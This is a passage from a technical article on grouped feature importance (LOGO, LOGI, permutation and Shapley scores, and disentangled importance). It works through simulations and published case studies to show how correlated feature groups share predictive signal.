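The value function above needs a newly trained model for every combination. Au and colleagues also define a version that needs only one model, which they used in their own experiments. The analyst shuffles all the columns together and records the loss, then restores the real values of the groups in $S$ and measures how far the loss falls. This version is much faster, but it creates unrealistic rows because the restored columns no longer match the shuffled ones.

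In the three-feature example, permuting with the best predictor gives scores of 3.9 for $A$, 3.9 for $B$ and 2 for $C$. These are exactly twice the scores from retraining, so both methods divide the credit in the same proportions. The proportions can differ for other targets. If the target is $B + C + \text{noise}$, retraining gives $A$ a score of 0.45 because $A$ helps predict $B$ when $B$ is missing, but permuting gives $A$ zero because the model doesn't use $A$.

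The same choice arises when researchers use Shapley values to explain individual predictions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of $f(X_1, X_2) = X_1$, which never uses $X_2$. A value function that accounts for the dependence between the features can still give $X_2$ credit, because it measures which features carry useful information. One that treats the features as independent gives $X_2$ no credit, because it measures which features the model uses.

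De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, argue for retraining when the purpose is to learn about the data. They give the example of a researcher testing for racial bias. If address and medical history are associated with race, an accurate model may not use the race column at all, and a method that examines only this model could give the false impression that race plays no role.

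Their formal argument is that a model can predict as well as possible while relying on a column that is not part of the true relationship. Replacing that column's values raises the loss, so the column appears important. A model retrained without the column can use the real inputs instead, so its loss need not rise. This argument works for LOGO, which keeps all the other columns available, but not for a Shapley average over every combination of columns, because some combinations lack the real inputs. The score of 0.45 for $A$ comes from those combinations.

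### The cost of computing the scores

Exact computation with retraining requires $2^k - 1$ models per data split, because every combination of the $k$ groups needs its own model except the empty one, which uses a constant prediction. Ten groups need 1,023 models, compared with 11 for LOGO, and twenty groups need more than a million. Exact computation is feasible with up to about ten groups and a fast algorithm. If the analyst publishes the value of every combination, readers can also look up any LOGI or LOGO score, or the effect of dropping two groups at once.

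With more groups, the simplest approach is to draw random orders, add the groups one at a time and average what each adds. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, use a different method, based on the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. They look for one score per feature such that the scores of the features in each combination add up, as nearly as possible, to that combination's value. The fit has to be exact for the full set. A combination's weight in this regression is

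$$\binom{k-2}{|S|-1}^{-1}$$

and the empty and full sets have a weight of 1. Williamson and Feng draw combinations with probabilities proportional to these weights, train a model for each and solve the regression.

The weights favour very small and very large combinations. With ten groups, about 38% of the draws fall on the 20 combinations that either contain a single group or lack a single group, so many draws are repeats that need no new model. Williamson and Feng prove that the estimates converge at the best possible rate if the number of draws grows in proportion to the number of rows. Verdinelli and Wasserman object that this could still mean thousands of refits. Grouping limits the number of refits, because ten groups never require more than 1,023 models, however many rows there are.

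Scores estimated by sampling still add up to the value of the full model, but unlike the exact scores, they can be negative. Williamson and Feng report that in practice the negative estimates are close to zero and have confidence intervals that include zero. In their application, predicting deaths in intensive care, different learning algorithms gave similar scores.

### Scoring groups or adding up single features

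An analyst who already has Shapley values for single features might add them up within each group. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) compares this shortcut with treating each group as one player from the start. Like SHAP, groupShapley explains individual predictions, so it divides up a predicted value rather than a reduction in loss, but the arithmetic of grouping is the same in both settings.

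Treating groups as players makes the calculation much shorter. The Shapley formula has $2^{M-1}$ terms for $M$ single features but only $2^{G-1}$ for $G$ groups. With 50 features in five groups, this cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. The results are also easier to read, because strongly dependent features tend to get many small Shapley values when scored individually.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, though the methods can also agree when these conditions don't hold. In simulations with ten Gaussian features, the methods differed more as the correlation between groups increased. Adding products of features from different groups to a linear model made no visible difference. But in a model with nonlinear pairwise terms across groups, the methods differed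 substantially even when the features were independent. This is surprising because, with independent features, a term involving only two features should contribute equally to both calculations. Error in the numerical integration may explain part of the difference.

Au and colleagues derive the difference algebraically for loss-based scores by splitting the value function into main effects and interactions. Each feature in a two-way interaction gets half the credit for it, whether or not the feature belongs to a larger group, so the interaction cancels out of the difference. Interactions among three or more features usually leave a remainder if they span more than one group. They suggest using this remainder to measure the higher-order interactions that a model has learned.

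That would be misleading when features are correlated. In their derivation, an "interaction" is any departure from additivity in the value function, including redundancy. The separate values of $A$ and $B$ sum to 7.605, but their joint value is 3.9, although the model only adds the two features. Redundancy among three features can therefore create a remainder even when the model itself has no interactions.

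### Splitting a group changes the credit

Suppose the second weather station stores its readings in two identical files. Let $B$ and $B'$ be the two copies. If the analyst keeps them in one group, nothing changes. If each file becomes its own group, $A$ now competes with two other groups that carry its signal. It arrives first in only a third of the orders and adds 0.0975 in the rest, so its score is

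$$\frac{3.8025 + 0.0975 + 0.0975}{3} = 1.3325$$

| | Copies in one group | Copies in two groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.95 | 1.3325 |
| B and B′ together | 1.95 | 2.5675 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The table contains the same information as before, but $A$ has lost almost a third of its credit to the second station. Only $C$ keeps its score, because it shares no signal with the others. The gap between 2.5675 and 1.95 is also the remainder from the previous comparison, and here it comes entirely from redundancy.

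With LOGO, by contrast, splitting the copies reduces the scores of $B$ and $B'$ to zero but leaves the score of $A$ at 0.0975. A group's LOGO score does not depend on how an analyst groups the columns outside it, as long as those columns stay the same.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes the same weakness in data valuation, where the players are sets of training rows and the scores can determine what each supplier earns. A supplier could raise its total payment by dividing its data among several nominal owners. The paper calls this a "shell company attack". With features, splitting a group can also lower its total credit. If any two of three features determine the target but none helps alone, a group containing two of them gets all the credit, but after a split those two features together get only two thirds. An analyst should choose the groups before seeing any scores, and ideally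 show how the results change under another reasonable grouping.

### The dispute about correlated features

Williamson and Feng write that Shapley values "clearly address the issue of correlated features". If two collinear features each predict the outcome, LOCO gives both of them zero, while the Shapley value gives both the same positive score. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree with the description but doubt that it solves the problem. They consider the model

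$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \varepsilon$$

and examine the score of $X_1$ in four cases. All features have a variance of 1.

| What the outcome depends on | Features | LOCO of $X_1$ | Shapley value of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $X_1$ (γ = 0) | Independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| Only $X_1$ (γ = 0) | Exact copies | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| Everything except $X_1$ (β = 0) | Independent | 0 | 0 |
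| Everything except $X_1$ (β = 0) | Exact copies | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

Both measures work well when the features are independent. When some features are exact copies of each other, Verdinelli and Wasserman find the Shapley value misleading. It is close to zero for a feature that generates the outcome if that feature has many copies, and it can be large for a feature that has no role in the equation for the outcome.

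The last entry in the table differs from the value in their 2023 preprint, $\gamma^2 d^2$, which cannot be right. If all the features equal $X_1$, the outcome is $(d-1)\gamma X_1 + \varepsilon$, so the features explain a variance of $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$ in total, which symmetry requires to be split equally among the $d$ features. With ten features and $\gamma = 1$, each gets 8.1 out of 81, whereas the preprint's formula would give 100 to $X_1$ alone. A more general formula in the same preprint, which uses $d$ for the number of other features, gives $\gamma^2 d^2/(d+1)$, which matches the equal split.

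The corrected value also weakens the argument. If $\beta = (d-1)\gamma$, the two rows with exact copies describe the same data, so no measure could distinguish them. The criticism is more convincing when the features are close but not identical. With the target $B + C + \text{noise}$, $A$ still receives 0.45, even though its coefficient could be shown to be zero with enough data.

Either way, dilution among copies is a practical problem because an analyst looking at a long list of features could overlook the signal. With ten copies, each scores a tenth of what a single copy would get. This is a milder reduction than under permutation importance, where splitting the coefficients evenly left each copy with 1%, but the signal could still be missed. Putting the copies in one group restores the full score.

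*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2026) lists situations in which the measures disagree. The paper is about how a medical treatment's effect varies between people, but its scores have the same structure as LOGI, LOGO and Shapley importance.

| Situation | LOGI | LOGO | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts only through interactions with others | Near zero | Can be large | Can be large |
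| It is highly correlated with one other feature | Can be large | Near zero | Can be large |
| It is highly correlated with many others | Can be large | Near zero | Near zero |
| It predicts only in combination with some of the others | Near zero | Near zero | Can be large |
| It predicts only in combination with all the others | Near zero | Can be large | Near zero |

In the last situation, the feature adds something only when it arrives after all the others, which happens in $1/d$ of the orders. Its Shapley score is therefore close to zero only when there are many features.

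### Whether the axioms justify the method

Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from a uniqueness theorem. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full set.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every combination get the same score.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any combination gets zero.
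- Linearity: if two value functions are added together, so are the scores.

Verdinelli and Wasserman question why these rules should apply to statistical models. Most combinations of features make poor predictors, and they see no reason for a feature's importance to depend on how it performs in them. They also see no reason for importance to be additive when features interact, and they find the numbers hard to interpret. A LOCO score of 7.2 means that dropping the feature raises the loss by 7.2, but a Shapley value of 7.2 doesn't correspond to any particular action.

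The small combinations matter to someone who could end up with them. The bike-rental company, for example, might be choosing among several data suppliers or expect some to close. It would then want the value of each combination it could afford, and an average over all of them would be of little help. Shapley scores are better suited to dividing a total, such as sharing a fixed payment among suppliers or summarising where a model's predictive power comes from.

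Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three different axioms. A feature should score zero exactly when the best predictor is not a function of it. The score should not depend on the feature's correlation with the others, and in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. Shapley values violate all three when features are correlated. But these axioms serve a different goal from the Shapley axioms, since they concern how the prediction responds to a feature rather than what the feature contributes to predictive value. A feature that merely substitutes for another deserves some credit under the Shapley axioms but none under Verdinelli and Wasserman's.

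Verdinelli and Wasserman sketch a modified Shapley value that gives more weight to combinations of features that predict well and are nearly independent of the feature in question. In two examples, this value came closer to decorrelated LOCO than ordinary LOCO did, but they present it only as a proof of concept.

Asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), a feature may join a combination only if its causal predecessors are already in it. If $B$ were known to precede $A$, only the orders with $B$ first would count. For the target $B + C + \text{noise}$, $A$ would then get 0 and $B$ would get 1, which removes $A$'s undeserved credit. For $A + B + C + \text{noise}$, $A$ would get 0.0975 and $B$ 3.8025. Because the causal order determines which feature gets credit for the shared signal, the results are only as reliable as the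 analyst's knowledge of that order. Some correlated features, such as readings from two weather stations recording the same air, have no causal order between them.

### Disentangled feature importance

Du and colleagues attribute the low scores of correlated features to a quantity that LOCO and conditional permutation share. This quantity is small when the other features nearly determine the feature being scored. The Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores in smaller models, so it can have the same problem when there are many correlated features. Disentangled feature importance scores independent hidden variables first, which avoids comparing a feature with others correlated with it.

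Here is how the method arrives at its scores of 1.95 for $A$ and $B$ in the three-feature example. The first step is to find independent variables from which the features can be rebuilt. At a correlation of 0.95, two standard normal variables $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ give

$$A = 0.81Z_1 + 0.59Z_2, \qquad B = 0.59Z_1 + 0.81Z_2$$

and $C$ needs no change, because it is already independent. The next step is to score the hidden variables. Since $A + B = 1.396(Z_1 + Z_2)$, each of the two contributes a variance of $1.396^2 = 1.95$. Finally, the method passes these scores back in proportion to the squared coefficients. $A$ receives $0.81^2 \times 1.95$ from $Z_1$ and $0.59^2 \times 1.95$ from $Z_2$, which add up to 1.95.

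For nonlinear relationships, the general formula is

$$\phi(X_l) = \sum_j E\left[\text{Var}\big(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-j}\big)\left(\frac{\partial S_l(Z)}{\partial Z_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\eta(Z)$ is the best prediction of the target from the hidden variables, and $S_l(Z)$ is the expected value of feature $l$ given those variables. The derivative measures how strongly the feature responds to each hidden variable. Du and colleagues find the hidden variables by optimal transport, which maps the features to independent variables while moving the data as little as possible. They add a smoothing penalty so that the method also works with categorical columns. The analyst fits one prediction model and one transformation, and doesn't need to refit for each combination of features.

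Disentangled importance and Shapley importance always agree in a linear model with two correlated standard normal features, which is why both give 1.95 here. They can differ when there are interactions. If the best prediction is $Z_1Z_2$, its variance is 1, and Shapley importance gives each variable half of it. Disentangled importance gives each variable the full 1, because fixing the other variable leaves all of that variation. The scores then total 2. This method counts an interaction among three variables three times, so its scores are shares of the explained variance only if the prediction is a sum of separate functions of the hidden variables.

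Exact copies can also make the scores add up to more than the features explain. In the example from Du and colleagues where each copy scores 4, the pair receives 8 although it explains only 4. Both columns follow the same hidden variable perfectly, so each gets full credit for it.

A group's score is the sum of its columns' scores. Regrouping the columns therefore doesn't change any column's score, unlike with grouped Shapley importance. Adding a duplicate column can still change the scores, because it changes the transformation.

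Du and colleagues, like Zhao and Williamson, analysed the resistance of 611 HIV-1 viruses to an antibody, using 832 features in 14 groups. They found 19 significant variables in the hidden space and 30 significant features among the original 832. The three highest-scoring groups described the antibody's binding site, positions that vary together with it, and sugar attachments that affect this antibody. These groups are correlated with one another, so any one of them may be dispensable.

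The scores depend on how the analyst measures distance in the transformation, which distribution the hidden variables follow and how strong the smoothing is. Du and colleagues regard each choice as defining a different quantity, so analysts should report all three with any published score. They recommend repeating the analysis at several smoothing levels when conclusions depend on small differences in rank. They also warn that the transformation is hard to estimate when there are many features and few rows. This applies to their own HIV data, which had more features than viruses.

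## Results where several measures were run on the same data

Au and colleagues computed five importance measures on a simulated dataset in which two of the three groups carry the same signal. The data have 1,000 rows and ten features per group. Two hidden variables, $U$ and $V$, are independent and standard normal, and the target is

$$Y = 2U + V + \text{noise}$$

with very little noise. Each feature in group 1 equals $U$, except that about a tenth of its values also contain a random error. Group 2 copies group 1 with tiny errors added. Group 3 comes from $V$ in the same way that group 1 comes from $U$. The model was a support vector machine with a radial kernel, a flexible method whose predictions depend on how close a new row is to the training rows.

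One of the five measures, group-only permutation, is a version of LOGI without retraining. It is the value of a single group under the permutation-based value function from the previous section. The Shapley scores here are based on the same function.

| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Ideal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGO | −0.01 (±0.02) | −0.00 (±0.02) | 1.01 (±0.22) | 0, 0, 1 |
| LOGI | 3.93 (±0.75) | 3.93 (±0.76) | 0.58 (±1.01) | 4, 4, 1 |
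| Grouped permutation | 2.64 (±0.07) | 2.57 (±0.09) | 1.75 (±0.05) | 2, 2, 2 |
| Group-only permutation | 6.04 (±0.37) | 5.90 (±0.35) | 1.76 (±0.39) | 6, 6, 2 |
| Grouped Shapley | 4.12 (±0.45) | 4.01 (±0.47) | 1.54 (±0.39) | 4, 4, 2 |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations over ten folds. The last column shows the scores a model would get if it predicted perfectly and took half of the effect of $U$ from group 1 and half from group 2.

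Group 3 has the highest score on LOGO but the lowest on the other four measures, because a model retrained without group 1 can still get $U$ from group 2, while no other group can supply the $V$ in group 3. LOGI ignores this overlap, so groups 1 and 2 each get credit for the full variance of $2U$, which is 4. Group 3's LOGI is below the ideal value of 1, possibly because $2U$ acts as noise for a model trained on group 3 alone, which makes overfitting more likely. The scores vary so much between folds that the shortfall could also be chance.

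The permutation scores depend on how the model divides $U$ between groups 1 and 2. With an even split, shuffling group 1 disturbs only half of the effect, so all three groups should score 2. Groups 1 and 2 scored higher, probably because shuffling one of them produces rows in which the two imply different values of $U$. Such rows are far from the training data, and a radial kernel's predictions shrink towards a constant as that distance grows. If the model had taken all of $U$ from group 1, the ideal scores would have been 8, 0 and 2.

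In group-only permutation, shuffling all the columns raises the loss to 10 above the full model's. Restoring group 1 brings back half of the effect of $U$ and lowers the loss by 6. The Shapley scores split the credit for $U$ equally between groups 1 and 2.

Au and colleagues recommend retraining over permutation when groups are highly correlated. In this simulation, the two retraining scores together show that group 1 has a lot of signal (LOGI of 3.93) and that the other groups can supply nearly all of it (LOGO of about zero). An analyst who saw only the LOGO scores could easily have concluded that groups 1 and 2 were worthless.

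### Correlation and size within groups

In a second simulation, Au and colleagues used four independent groups. The same formula linked each of the first three to the target, and the fourth had no effect. When the features within every group had a correlation of about 0.9, all the measures gave the first three groups equal scores. When the correlation was lower in groups 2 and 3, their scores fell. Group 3 was the least correlated, and its permutation score with a random forest was less than half of group 1's. The forests tended to make their first splits on features from group 1, whether or not those features affected the target.

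Au and colleagues conclude that none of the measures reflected the groups' true importance, but part of the drop may be real, because groups with equal coefficients can differ in importance if their internal correlations differ. The formula contains the terms $-4X_5 - 6X_7$, whose combined variance rises with the correlation between the two features. Going by the published description of the data, that variance is about 91 in group 1 and 55 in group 3. The formula has other terms, so the total may change by a different amount.

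A third simulation concerned group size. The target was $2X_1 + 2X_3 + 2X_7$ plus noise. Group 1 had six features, including $X_1$ and $X_3$, and group 2 had two, including $X_7$. Group 1's Shapley score was about twice group 2's. Some researchers divide a group's score by its number of features, which would rank group 2 higher even though it carries half as much signal.

### Smartphone behaviour and conscientiousness

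Au and colleagues also analysed real data, using a random forest to predict how conscientious people say they are. The dataset has 1,821 features of smartphone behaviour, many of which fall into five groups. Two of the groups stood out:

| Measure | App usage | Overall phone usage |
|---|---|---|
| LOGO | 0.011 (±0.019) | 0.009 (±0.014) |
| LOGI | 0.041 (±0.069) | 0.032 (±0.080) |
| Grouped permutation | 0.028 (±0.005) | 0.009 (±0.003) |
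| Group-only permutation | 0.032 (±0.009) | 0.007 (±0.011) |
| Grouped Shapley | 0.031 (±0.012) | 0.012 (±0.008) |

App usage ranks first on all five measures, though its lead on LOGO is negligible. The other three groups (mobility, music and communication) have LOGO scores of 0.001 or less.

For an additive model that predicts perfectly, a group's permutation score is twice its LOGO score even if the group shares no signal with the others. Half of the permutation score of 0.028 is 0.014, which is close to the LOGO score of 0.011, so the gap between the two scores is little evidence of shared signal. The higher LOGI score could indicate some overlap, but it varies too much between folds to be conclusive.

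The permutation score is also far more precise. With the correction for overlapping training sets described earlier, app usage's LOGO importance is about 1.3 standard errors above zero, while its permutation score is about 12 standard errors above zero. The forest clearly uses the app data, but it is less clear that a forest retrained without them would predict worse.

### Four simulations with rising correlation

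Verdinelli and Wasserman compared LOCO, its normalised and decorrelated versions, and Shapley values as the correlation between features increased. Each of their four simulations had 1,000 rows, and they averaged the estimates over 100 repetitions.

They scored a feature $W$. In the first simulation, $Y = 5W + \text{noise}$, and $W$ was correlated with an irrelevant feature $Z_1$. In the second, $Y = 5\cos W + 5\cos Z_1 + \text{noise}$. In the third, the target was $1.5WZ_1$ plus noise when a switch feature was positive and $Z_3Z_4$ plus noise when it was negative, with the same correlation within each pair. Verdinelli and Wasserman published their estimates as curves. For the best predictor, the definitions of the measures give these exact values:

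| Simulation | Correlation | LOCO | Normalised LOCO | Decorrelated LOCO | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| First | 0.9 | 4.75 | 25 | 25 | 14.9 |
| Second | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second | 0.9 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Third | 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.47 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.21 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.70 |

The estimated curves showed the same pattern. Correlation affected decorrelated LOCO least, and in the second and third simulations the Shapley value moved in the opposite direction from LOCO. In the second, the two cosines increasingly rise and fall together, so the explanation given for $A$ and $B$ in the three-feature example applies here too.

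Verdinelli and Wasserman report that normalised LOCO did better than the Shapley value most of the time. The second simulation does not show this advantage, since both measures nearly double when the correlation reaches 0.9.

In the fourth simulation, $Y = 5W + \text{noise}$ again, but now $Z_1 = 3W^2 + \text{noise}$. $W$ and $Z_1$ are uncorrelated, although $Z_1$ nearly determines the size of $W$. $Z_1$ contains no information about the sign of $W$, so it cannot replace $W$ as a predictor, and all four measures should give $W$ a score of 25. The estimate of decorrelated LOCO was much too low, which Verdinelli and Wasserman attribute to regions with few data. When $W = 2$, real values of $Z_1$ are around 12, but the decorrelated score also requires predictions for $W = 2$ with $Z_1$ near 0.

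This explanation may be incomplete. They say they used residual forests in all their examples, and the true relationship in this simulation is linear, so the linear part of such a forest should have extrapolated well.

### A classifier for difficult auctions

In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items, and the auctioneer looks for the most valuable set of compatible bids. A fast method accepts the highest bids first, but it can miss much better combinations. In *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions*, Kang (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how far this method falls short of the best solution. The network uses 20 features in six groups.

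Kang computed LOGO by setting each group's columns to zero, retraining the network with three random seeds and recording the mean absolute error. Kang also shuffled single features without retraining and recorded the squared error.

| Group | LOGO (absolute error) | Highest permutation scores (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict structure | −0.0013 | Spread of value-to-capacity ratios: 0.008 |
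| Bid value statistics | −0.0011 | Mean bid value: 0.013; spread of bid values: 0.009 |
| Bid density | −0.0007 | |
| Bottleneck tightness | −0.0005 | |
| Capacity and utilisation | −0.0005 | |
| Value-congestion correlation | +0.0002 | |

The three features with the highest permutation scores belong to the two groups with the most negative LOGO scores. The trained network depends on these features, but a retrained network seems to do without either group, which suggests that each group shares signal with features outside it. The permutation and LOGO scores use different losses, so their sizes are not comparable.

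The minus signs mean little, because the results are compatible with all six LOGO scores being exactly zero. Kang gives no error bars for the changes, and the full network's error ranged from 0.032 to 0.035 across seeds, a spread more than twice as large as any LOGO score.

The feature definitions give better evidence of redundancy. One feature in the conflict group is the number of bids times the average number of items per bid, divided by the number of items. This equals the average number of bids per item, a feature in the bid density group, so removing either group alone leaves that information in place. The two groups at the top of the table also both use bid values, so Kang could test for further overlap by removing them together.

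In another experiment in the paper, the variation in bid density alone separated difficult auctions from easy ones almost perfectly. A group containing such a feature presumably has a high LOGI, but its LOGO was slightly negative. The two experiments probably used different data, though, because the full network classified only 94.7% of its test cases correctly.

### Detecting AI-written text

*Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) replicated a system that distinguishes human from AI-written text and identifies which of six language models wrote a text. It trained random forests on linguistic features and added seven groups of style features, such as punctuation and sentence structure. Some forests also received "predictability outputs", class probabilities from a network that measures how predictable each word is to language models.

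They scored each group by the drop in macro F1, an accuracy measure averaged over classes, and averaged the results over three seeds. Only lexical diversity, which describes how varied a text's vocabulary is, had a clear effect:

| Task | LOGO of lexical diversity without predictability outputs | With predictability outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI, English | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Human or AI, Spanish | 0.067 | 0.006 |
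| Which model, English | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| Which model, Spanish | 0.028 | 0.023 |

Only the other available features change in this comparison, so differences in lexical diversity's score can be attributed to them. The predictability outputs replace nearly all of what lexical diversity contributes to separating human from AI text. When the task is to identify the model, lexical diversity keeps about two thirds of its score, which means that much of its signal for that task is unique.

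Permutation gave the same main ranking. In the forest with predictability outputs, shuffling those outputs lowered F1 by 0.299 on average, and shuffling lexical diversity lowered it by 0.035. Skurla and colleagues report scores for forests with and without the predictability outputs, which imply a LOGO of about 0.26, so removing the outputs reduces performance nearly as much as shuffling them. SHAP also ranked the predictability outputs first and lexical diversity above the other style groups.

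The other six style groups had average LOGO scores between −0.001 and 0.004 without the outputs, and between −0.001 and 0 with them. Their permutation scores were also close to zero. Skurla and colleagues suggest that these groups are either redundant or too unstable to help.

A shift between the training and test data is another possible cause. The forest was trained on legal documents, tweets and Wikipedia articles but tested on news and reviews. Without the predictability outputs, its F1 in telling human from AI text in English was 0.43, which is worse than random guessing. A style group may have been informative in training but not on the new kinds of text. Computing the scores on held-out texts of the original kinds would help to distinguish this cause from redundancy.

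### A detector built on the layers of a language model

A language model that receives a document as context may already have seen it in training. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such cases. For each of 10 to 17 layers, they measured how far the model's internal state moves in a fixed direction when the document is present, then combined these measurements in a logistic regression with one feature per layer. They used 250 documents and measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

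Removing one layer at a time in four language models lowered the AUC by at most 0.006. Such a small drop could mean that the layers are redundant or that they are uninformative, but other results in the paper show that they are informative. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best single layer had an AUC of 0.750 by itself, compared with 0.786 for the complete detector, so that layer has signal and the others can replace it.

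In the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the best single layer reached 0.670, while the complete detector reached 0.950. No single layer was necessary for the full result. The signal seems to be spread over many layers, with enough overlap to make up for the loss of any one.

Removing a layer sometimes improved the detector considerably. Dropping layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B raised the AUC by 0.060, and dropping layer 16 of Mistral-7B raised it by 0.069. Yu and colleagues describe layer 14 as the best on its own, but they name layer 10 in a separate analysis of 50 documents.

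These gains are surprisingly large, since estimating one unnecessary coefficient from about 200 training documents should hurt performance very little. A few extreme values or badly scaled features might explain the gains. They are also the largest of many changes measured on the same documents, and picking the largest tends to exaggerate the benefit. Testing the reduced detector on new documents would show how much of the improvement is real.

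### A router for debates between AI agents

*AIM* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) trained a router for several AI agents that debate a question about an image, a recording or a video before answering it. The router chooses whether the agents exchange evidence as text, as a graph, as excerpts from the original material, or in some combination. Its features fall into four groups. To test whether all four were necessary, *AIM* compared the complete router with routers that each used only one group.

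| Router | Average accuracy over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No routing (best fixed combination) | about 72.1% |
| Expected gain from each form of evidence | 72.3% |
| Confidence in the first answer | 73.0% |
| Missing evidence | 73.5% |
| Question type | 73.7% |
| All four groups | 74.8% |

This comparison resembles LOGI, with the best fixed combination serving as the constant prediction. The four separate gains sum to about 4.0 percentage points, but the complete router gains only 2.7. This suggests that the groups share some of their signal, since the router's gain would be closer to 4.0 if their contributions were entirely separate.

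The complete router was still 1.2 points better than the best single-group router, so the other groups contain some information that question type does not. Fan and colleagues conclude that the router's accuracy comes from using all four groups. Their comparison supports using more than one group, but showing that each of the four is necessary would require retraining the router on every set of three.

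## How to check whether a low score hides shared signal

A LOGO score near zero can mean that a group has no useful signal or that other groups carry the same signal. An analyst can usually distinguish these cases with a few extra model fits. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least compute and continue if groups may interact or if the signal may be spread across many of them.

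### Training on the group alone

The first check takes one extra model per group. The analyst trains on the group by itself and compares its LOGI, the gain over a constant prediction, with its LOGO. A high LOGI beside a near-zero LOGO means that the group has signal which the other groups can supply. In terms of the value function,

$$\text{LOGI}(G) - \text{LOGO}(G) = v(G) + v(\text{rest}) - v(\text{all})$$

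For $A$ in the running example, at a correlation of 0.95 with $B$, the difference is 3.8025 − 0.0975 = 3.705. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2024) uses the same comparison for single features. A positive difference indicates redundancy, and a negative one indicates synergy, meaning that the features predict more together than the sum of their separate values.

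The check fails when a group's signal appears only in combination with other groups. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* gives an example with $Y = ZW + \text{noise}$, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent standard normal features and a third feature, $Q$, is a noisy copy of $Z$. None of the three predicts $Y$ alone, so every LOGI is zero. If $Q$ and $Z$ have a correlation of 0.95, the LOGO of $Z$ is 0.0975 and that of $Q$ is zero. $Z$ therefore scores low on both measures, even though $Y$ can't be predicted once both $Z$ and $Q$ are removed.

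### Predicting the group from the others

In the second check, the analyst trains a model to predict the group's columns from all the columns outside the group, without using the target. This takes up to one model per column. In the running example, $B$ predicts 90% of the variance of $A$. When the other columns predict the group almost perfectly, a low LOGO score is poor evidence that the group is irrelevant. If they contain no information about the group, shared signal cannot explain the low score.

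The model should use all the other columns at once, because pairwise correlations would miss a feature like $D$, the scaled sum of 25 independent features.

Averaging how well the other groups predict each of a group's columns can mislead. Suppose a group has ten independent columns with equal variance. One duplicates a column in another group, and the other nine are noise. The other groups predict only 10% of the group's variance, but that 10% includes everything useful. In a linear model, the analyst can avoid this problem by using the other groups to predict the weighted sum that the group contributes to the model's output.

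This check also cannot show whether the groups share information about the target, because $B$ predicts $A$ equally well whether the target is $A + B$ or $A - B$.

### Removing groups together

Removing two groups at once and retraining shows how well the model performs when neither group can substitute for the other. Ten groups form 45 pairs, so testing every pair requires 45 more models per data split.

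The joint score should be compared with the sum of the two separate scores, because removing more columns usually reduces performance more, even if their signals don't overlap. The separate scores for $A$ and $B$ add up to 0.195, but their joint score is 3.9. The check also flags $Z$ and $Q$, whose separate scores add up to 0.0975 and whose joint score is 1.

Removing groups in pairs is not enough when three or more carry the same signal. If three columns are identical, removing any two does not raise the error. If the target is $D$ plus noise, removing $D$ and one of its 25 components raises the squared error by 0.04, although all 26 features together explain a variance of 1. In such cases the analyst has to remove whole clusters, chosen by correlation or by knowledge of what the columns measure.

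da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, found such a cluster in data on hard drives. They reproduced a published Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event, which ranks drives by their risk of failure using the drives' own health readings. The data covered 12,815 healthy drives and 5,089 failed ones. The model's C-index, the share of comparable pairs that it ranks in the right order, was 0.9595. Da Silva and Alvares looked for any single reading whose removal lowered the C-index by at least 0.03, a threshold they had set in advance, and found none. They then removed clusters:

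| Readings removed | Drop in C-index |
|---|---|
| Three measures of age and use | 0.092 |
| Three measures of degradation | −0.002 |
| All six | 0.077 |

A drive that has run longer has also survived longer, so the age readings give the model a shortcut. Da Silva and Alvares conclude that correlated features can share a shortcut that removing them one at a time does not reveal.

However, they removed the clusters from the frozen model without retraining it. The drop of 0.092 therefore measures how heavily the fitted model depends on the age readings, and a retrained model might recover some of that loss from the remaining readings. The lack of retraining probably also explains the last row. A frozen model can do better without six readings than without three of them because its remaining coefficients may suit the reduced data badly, whereas the best retrained predictor could do no better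 with all six removed.

Freezing also changes how to interpret a joint removal. In the running example, setting $A$ to its mean in the full model raises the squared error by 1, and setting both $A$ and $B$ to their means raises it by 3.9. The joint rise is nearly twice the sum of the separate rises because the two effects reinforce each other, not because either feature could have replaced the other. To show that readings in the drive data can replace one another, an analyst would have to retrain after every removal of a single reading or a cluster.

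### The overlap formula and what it can hide

The analyst can also measure overlap by adding groups instead of removing them:

$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = v(A) + v(B) - v(A \text{ and } B)$$

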